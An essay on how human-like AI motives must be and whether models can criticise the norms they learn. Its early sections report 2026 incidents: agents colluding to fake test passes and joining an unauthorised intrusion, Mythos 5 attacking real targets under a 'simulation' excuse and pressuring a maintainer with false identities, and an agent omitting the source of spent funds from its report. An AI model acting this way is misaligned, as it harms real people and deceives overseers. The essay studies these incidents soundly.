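In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether safety requires human-like motives. He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that training leaves an AI with a mix of strange drives, and that a superintelligence acting on them would produce a world worthless to people. Carlsmith grants that the drives may well be strange, and that any slightly wrong long-term goal could be disastrous if something very powerful pursued it without limit. But he argues that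 nobody should build an AI to pursue long-term goals in that way. An AI that follows instructions safely mainly needs to reject certain actions, such as deceiving its operators or seizing power, and it can do so without sharing anyone's vision of the future.

Carlsmith compares an AI whose reasons differ from a human's with image-recognition programs, which don't see as people do. Doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a child can fool these programs, yet the programs can be reliable enough for practical use. Likewise, an AI could refuse to break into a computer for reasons no human would give, and still be reliable enough if it refused whenever it had the opportunity to break in. He also thinks that training on human text gives AI an advantage over natural selection. Evolution could not make people care directly about spreading their genes, because for most of history nobody had that concept.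 By contrast, a language model has a concept of honesty long before post-training tries to make it honest.

Carlsmith acknowledges that this is risky. An AI with any long-term goals might look for the nearest plan that its scruples don't rule out, and strange motives make it harder to predict which cases it will get right. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in machines smarter than people, although he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work. His argument requires an AI to reliably refuse certain acts rather than share human values, but several agents failed to meet this lower standard in 2026.

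### Agents that recognised the norm

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. Each agent was told to attack a target using only one particular weakness, but many of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 1,200 did so. About 700 of these then joined an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the records at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. They found that the agents were mostly looking for clues about how the test was scored, so that they could fake a pass.

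Over 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board during the attack took part. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's efforts to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The agents did show some regard for norms, since they were loyal and generous to one another, as gang members can be. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so a disposition that developers wanted may have contributed to the misconduct.

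The numbers may make these conclusions look more secure than they are. Wijk and colleagues had six days and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. They warn that these readers often made mistakes and tended to adopt the outlook of the agents they were reading about. About 95 per cent of the participants were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in its own tests that month. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, sometimes against real people and organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, an agent offered malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. He refused,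 and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

An agent can fail because it lacks a norm or because it lacks a fact, and in a few of these incidents ignorance of the facts explains much of the failure. Anthropic examined cases in which its models attacked real systems after being wrongly told that they had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased model stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but in most reruns from the same point it carried on.

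Ignorance explains much less of Mythos 5's behavior. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic found that it had seen strong evidence that it was not. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the earlier history, were much more likely to conclude that the situation was real. When researchers made the signs of reality clearer, the model acknowledged more possible harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence left no doubt.

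According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI's follow-up study found that the model attacked just as often when researchers told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When asked whether the attack would be harmful, the model said it would be, then went ahead. It sometimes wrongly concluded that a real target was simulated, but never that a simulated target was real, and AISI calls this motivated reasoning.

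People make the same kind of excuses, and these usually show that the norm influences them to some degree, since people don't excuse what they consider harmless. That inference is weaker for a model that learned from a vast number of human excuses. Here the excuse doesn't even seem to have controlled the action, because weakening the excuse didn't change the action. Anthropic admits that it was wrong at first to infer its models' beliefs from what they said they believed.

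Smaller incidents follow the same pattern, in which a model raises an ethical concern, finds an excuse and acts anyway. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that an agent needed some test currency and found an account whose password was publicly known. The agent asked itself whether spending the funds was ethical, decided that they were worthless and effectively abandoned, and spent them. It may have been right about their value, but its final report left out where the money had come from. OpenAI concluded that the model had relied on its own estimate of the harm instead of the owner's permission.

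A different failure occurred when Claude Haiku 4.5 had to demonstrate how to use web pages. Exame reports that it came across a page about an unsolved murder, invented a tip and sent it to the police, who received it as spam. Its instructions prohibited several sensitive actions but didn't mention submitting forms. Like the agents that passed on private details while running errands, the model seems to have failed to recognize that a norm applied. Nothing suggests that it recognized the norm and overrode it.

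### What tests without safeguards can show

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and with some safety filters disabled. Anthropic and OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* therefore rightly warns against reading 10 runs in 122 as a failure rate for products on sale. The tasks were also unusual, and nothing in the refrigerator company's inbox resembles them. An agent assigned to break into computers has permission to do most of what a decent agent would refuse, so only its choice of target separates success from wrongdoing.

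Tests without filters are more informative about a model's dispositions, though. A filter is a separate program that blocks certain actions, and it would stop a ruthless agent and a careless one alike. Without it, behaviour in the test depends on the model and whatever character its training produced. These tests are therefore weak evidence of how often customers will come to harm, but good evidence that some models can recognise a norm and still not reliably follow it when a task is hard to finish without breaking it.

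The weakness also seems to vary between models, and training seems to affect it. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. In a separate test, Anthropic found that more training on values reduced biased reasoning. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were correct. Researchers therefore can't tell whether the models would have held back if the target had been real, and testing them on a real target would put somebody at risk.

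## Whether an imitator can criticise the norms it learned

Reliably following the norms one has learned is a virtue only if the norms are good. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes that this is stealing and that he will go to hell for it. If he had followed his elders' teaching more reliably, he would have handed Jim over. Huck never concludes that the norm itself is wrong, but the abolitionists did, although many of them had also grown up among people who accepted slavery.

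### A model from a slave-owning society

Suppose developers train a language model only on text from a society that accepts slavery, then ask it whether one person may own another. Pretraining rewards the model for forecasting what its writers would say, so its most likely answer is yes. But the same text would probably contain material for a different answer:

- **Dissent.** In 1688, Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery by appealing to the golden rule.
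- **Principles that people accepted but applied unevenly.** The Declaration of Independence says that all men are created equal, and many of the men who signed it owned slaves.
- **Testimony.** Olaudah Equiano published an account of his own enslavement in 1789.

The model would also lack a good deal:

- **The aftermath.** Defenders of slavery predicted that abolition would bring ruin, and the model couldn't find out whether they were right.
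- **Testimony that nobody wrote down.** Several American states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, so most of them left no account.
- **Experience.** The model has never belonged to anyone, or spent weeks on a raft with someone who did.

A speech Frederick Douglass gave in 1852 shows how far a critic can get with the first list. Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, said he didn't need to prove that a slave was a man, because slaveholders had already conceded it in their own laws. Those laws punished slaves for disobedience, which treats them as responsible for what they do. They also banned teaching slaves to read, which presumes that slaves, unlike cattle, could learn. A model that had read those statutes and reasoned well could notice the same contradiction.

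However, people can remove a contradiction by giving up either side of it. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, said that the founders had been wrong to assume the equality of races and that the new government rested on the opposite idea. He removed the contradiction by changing his principles to fit his practice. Consistency alone would give a model no reason to prefer Douglass's solution to Stephens's.

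### Models trained only on old text

Researchers have begun to build models that could test part of this. Training a model from scratch on old text alone is a cleaner method than asking a modern chatbot to pretend that it lives in the past, because the chatbot can't reliably keep modern knowledge out of its answers. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) examined this problem using 250 passages from books of 1905 to 1914 on subjects that people now understand quite differently.

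Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained talkie, the largest such model described so far, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026) then compared its moral verdicts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They turned twelve old survey questions into unfinished sentences without moral vocabulary, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is", and asked each model for a one-word judgment and a reason. They sampled 25 answers per item and gave priority to each model's most common position.

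The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve items. The old model called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful", because differences of race were "hostile to harmony". On five of the eight items taken from Gallup polls, it agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll. Those polls came after the model's cutoff, some by decades, so the three mismatches may reflect changes in opinion and are not evidence that the model had reasoned its way to disagreeing with its sources.

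Other historical models also reproduce the outlook of the texts they were trained on. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) prompted a small model trained on pre-1918 Polish with "The Jewish question in Galicia", and the model continued with a stock antisemitic figure, a tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. This is only one sample, and the prompt invited it. A larger model given a neutral opening continued with a birth notice. In *TimeCapsule* (2026), a model trained on nineteenth-century text places "progress" near "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", while a modern model places it near "improvement" and "invention".

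These tests leave open whether a model can criticise its period, because none of them prompted it to. A one-word verdict chosen for being typical is very unlikely to contain dissent. Slavery also wasn't among the twelve items, and a pre-1931 English corpus would be a poor test of it because the corpus includes decades of writing from after abolition. A better experiment would remove the antislavery writing, keep the Declaration and the statutes, and see whether the model could find Douglass's contradiction when asked to look for inconsistencies.

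The researchers would have to guard against modern influence. Talkie's training data accidentally included some later text, so it has information about the United Nations. Levine and colleagues also used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers in post-training, and they concede that this shaped its behaviour anachronistically. If the chat version of talkie condemned slavery on grounds not found in its sources, they might have come from Claude.

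### Imitation and innovation

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, the psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) give a general reason to expect little criticism from an imitator. They distinguish passing on what others believe from finding out what is true. Writing, print and libraries transmit beliefs whether or not those beliefs are correct, and Yiu and colleagues think language models belong with these technologies. Perception, experiment and theory-building differ because evidence from the world can show their conclusions to be wrong. A culture needs both, since imitation would be useless if nobody discovered anything worth imitating.

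They tested this with tools. In one task, participants had to draw a circle without a compass and could choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler is a drawing instrument, like a compass, but only the teapot would work. In a control task, participants chose the object that went best with a compass, and the right answer was the ruler.

| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes best | Chose the useful object when asked to solve the problem |
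|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough for this kind of innovation. These results are now dated, and even at the time the table suggested that the limit was not fixed. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 found the useful object 9 per cent of the time, while its successor GPT-4 found it 76 per cent of the time, not far behind the children.

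Later systems have solved much harder problems than choosing a teapot. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose variations of a program and an automatic test to score them. The test provides the feedback from the world that Yiu and colleagues said imitation lacks.

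The comparison with ethics is less encouraging because no program can score a proposed moral norm the way it can count multiplications. The nearest substitutes are consistency with other norms, the consequences of living by the norm, and the objections of the people it affects. A model trained on text can check consistency by itself, but it depends on what people have reported for the consequences and objections.

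### How a copy can be better than its sources

A model trained by imitation can outperform the people it copies without any outside test. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, roughly beginners. The model played at about 1500 when its temperature was set very low, which makes a model favour its most probable answer. Weak players blunder in different ways, and at most points in a game their blunders are less common than the sensible move, so a model that always picks the most common move avoids most of the blunders.

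The arithmetic is that of a majority vote. Suppose eleven judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least six of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), summed over k = 6 to 11, ≈ 0.92

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of eleven. The panel is right 92 per cent of the time, although none of its members is right more than 70 per cent of the time.

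The improvement depends on the judges' mistakes being independent. If all eleven judges are right about the same 70 per cent of questions and wrong about the same 30 per cent, they vote together every time, and the majority is still right only 70 per cent of the time. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each judge independently has a 30 per cent chance of answering a particular question correctly, the majority has about an 8 per cent chance.

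Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit in chess. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attribute to less variety in the games.

Some moral errors, like blunders in chess, vary from person to person. One adviser loses her temper and another favours his own family, so a model that combined the advice of a thousand people could be fairer than most of them. But the errors that moral reformers fight are usually shared. In a slave state, the ministers, judges and newspaper editors learned from one another and often profited from the same plantations, so their agreement was little better evidence than a single opinion. Enslaved people were best placed to correct them, but few could publish.

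That also weakens another way an imitator might surpass its sources. If people write mainly about what they know best, a model can learn medicine from doctors and sailing from sailors, and so know more than any of them. But on slavery, the least writing came from enslaved people, who knew best what being owned was like.

### Exaggerated norms and narrower ones

Always choosing the most common answer removes scattered mistakes, but it also removes disagreement, as it did with the verdicts on the father who read his daughter's diary. A model that does this is more extreme than the people it learned from when reasonable people differ, and it never gives the critics' answer when most people are wrong.

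Models seem to exaggerate some human moral preferences. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave 52 models dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to spare. Larger open models were generally closer to human preferences, but many models put more weight on particular principles than people do.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by inaction, and the models showed this bias more strongly. Unlike the people, most models were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The researchers compared models before and after they were trained to be chatbots, and concluded that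 this training was the likely source. So part of what looks like an exaggerated human norm may be a side effect of making a model cautious.

The models' values also differ from people's in content. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate from 0 to 4 how wrong the acts were in 116 short scenes, such as a teenager chuckling at an amputee or an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. He compared their ratings with those of an American sample surveyed about ten years earlier. On average, the models judged offences against care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and offences against loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty, and it grew with model capability for almost every company.

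This could be the beginning of moral criticism. Reformers have often appealed to care and fairness against loyalty and authority, and perhaps more capable models have better moral insight. But Kirgis found that models from the same company resembled one another, which fits the more mundane explanation that they learned the preferences of the company's training staff. He also raises the possibility that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train for directly. He did not test any causes, and the evidence about size is mixed, since Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models matched people's moral and political values more closely.

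Criticising the majority's view also takes more than differing from it. A critic can say what the majority believes and why it is mistaken, which requires understanding that view. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) report in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that post-training can damage this ability. For each of three models, they trained separate copies towards each end of six dimensions of cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. The training material was everyday choices on which both sides were reasonable.

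As intended, the copies soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. But further training also made the copies worse at answering from the other side when explicitly told to. A copy trained towards individualism increasingly gave the individualist answer even when told to give the collectivist one.

Dierking and colleagues found that such a copy failed to give the other answer mostly because it could no longer tell which answer that was, rather than because it was refusing. Extra training on recognising the two sides restored much of this ability and left the model's own default largely unchanged. A model can therefore hold a firm view and still understand opposing ones, but ordinary post-training doesn't guarantee it. The experiment used a deliberately one-sided training signal, and Dierking and colleagues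 say it isn't meant to describe released models, whose training combines many aims.

The training signal need not be extreme to have a strong effect. Suppose that 55 per cent of raters prefer one answer to another. A standard way of turning such comparisons into rewards gives the first answer a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If the model began by giving the two answers equal probability, the best policy after reward training gives them these odds:

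P(first) / P(second) = (0.55 / 0.45)^β

The higher β is, the less the training penalises straying from the original model. With β = 1, the model gives the first answer 55 per cent of the time, as the raters would. With β = 10 it does so 88 per cent of the time, and with β = 25 more than 99 per cent, so its answers barely reflect the raters' nearly even split.

### Extending principles and drawing on experience

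Whether a model could be a moral critic depends partly on what moral critics do. On one view, they mainly extend principles that people already accept. The Germantown Quakers asked their neighbours to apply the golden rule to people they had left out, and Douglass used the slaveholders' own statutes to argue against them. Language models ought to be good at this. They have learned the principles, can compare thousands of cases without tiring, and have no property of their own to protect. A model trained on text from many periods also has a record of how earlier criticism went. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) argues that dated text reveals how public feeling about subjects such as slavery shifted. The model could learn which kinds of excuse for excluding people later looked shameful, and look for similar excuses now.

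Stephens's reply is still the difficulty, because something has to explain why the slaveholders should have given up slavery and not the principle of equality. Huck acts against slavery because he has spent time with Jim and come to know the person it treats as property. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes this as sympathy winning against a bad morality. Huck has no argument for what he does, and he is in the wrong by his own principles.

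Experience can also produce criticism for which the existing language has no words. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker retells how Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When Wood claimed unemployment benefit, she could only say that her reasons were personal. Women who met to discuss her case found that they had all had similar experiences, which they decided to call "sexual harassment". A model trained on everything published before that meeting would have encountered many jokes about secretaries and hardly any complaints. It could have applied the principle that people shouldn't suffer for doing their jobs, but very little in its training text would have shown that the principle covered Wood's treatment.

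This objection is weaker against a model in use than against one trained only on old books. Many people now tell chatbots about their jobs and marriages. A model that could compare these accounts might detect a common grievance, as the women did when they met, and might do so before any of the people who had it. It would still be relying on testimony, but so did most abolitionists, who had never been slaves. It is more doubtful that a model could pick out the grievance unprompted, because current models often miss moral considerations that nobody points out.

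A critic's standing is separate from the soundness of the criticism. Michael Walzer argued in *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987) that effective critics usually belong to the society they criticise and appeal to values they share with it. They live under its norms and can lose friends or their freedom by objecting. A model doesn't belong to a community in this way and risks nothing by speaking. This is a reason to doubt its sincerity, and perhaps its right to reproach anyone, but it doesn't weaken its argument. Douglass's point about the reading laws would have been just as sound if a machine had made it.

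A model that can't criticise norms may still help people to do so. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict that model's moral verdicts. Those who talked to talkie, the old model, reported reflecting more on their own perspective and values. They also lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty, from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while the other group's rating hardly changed. The criticism came from the participants, since talkie had only repeated its sources.

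### Whose norms

A model that imitates "human" norms imitates some people's norms more than others', because people disagree and don't all write equally often. According to Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, when a historian asked 70 copies of talkie about themselves, they were overwhelmingly male, and often Londoners with occupations such as physician, journalist or gentleman. These were the kinds of people who published in English in the nineteenth century. The historian also thinks that talkie's conversation sounds more Victorian than its cutoff would suggest because its makers used etiquette manuals in post-training, which would mean that a second, much smaller group of authors shaped the manners of the whole model.

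The same two selections happen in modern models. Pretraining favours whoever writes most, and post-training favours the raters and the company that instructs them. Dierking and colleagues propose letting developers set the mixture of views openly. For questions with several legitimate views, a developer would specify how often the model's answers should express each one. Training would then improve the answers while keeping the mixture close to that target. In their tests, the method moved a model closer to a chosen mixture on one cultural dimension while it improved on another.

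This makes the choice visible, but somebody still has to decide which questions belong on the list and whose opinions set the proportions. A developer who polled the voters of South Carolina in 1850 would have found overwhelming support for slavery. Most of the state's people were enslaved, and a poll that included them would have had a very different result. To include them, the developer would first have had to accept that their opinions counted as much as their owners', which the voters denied.
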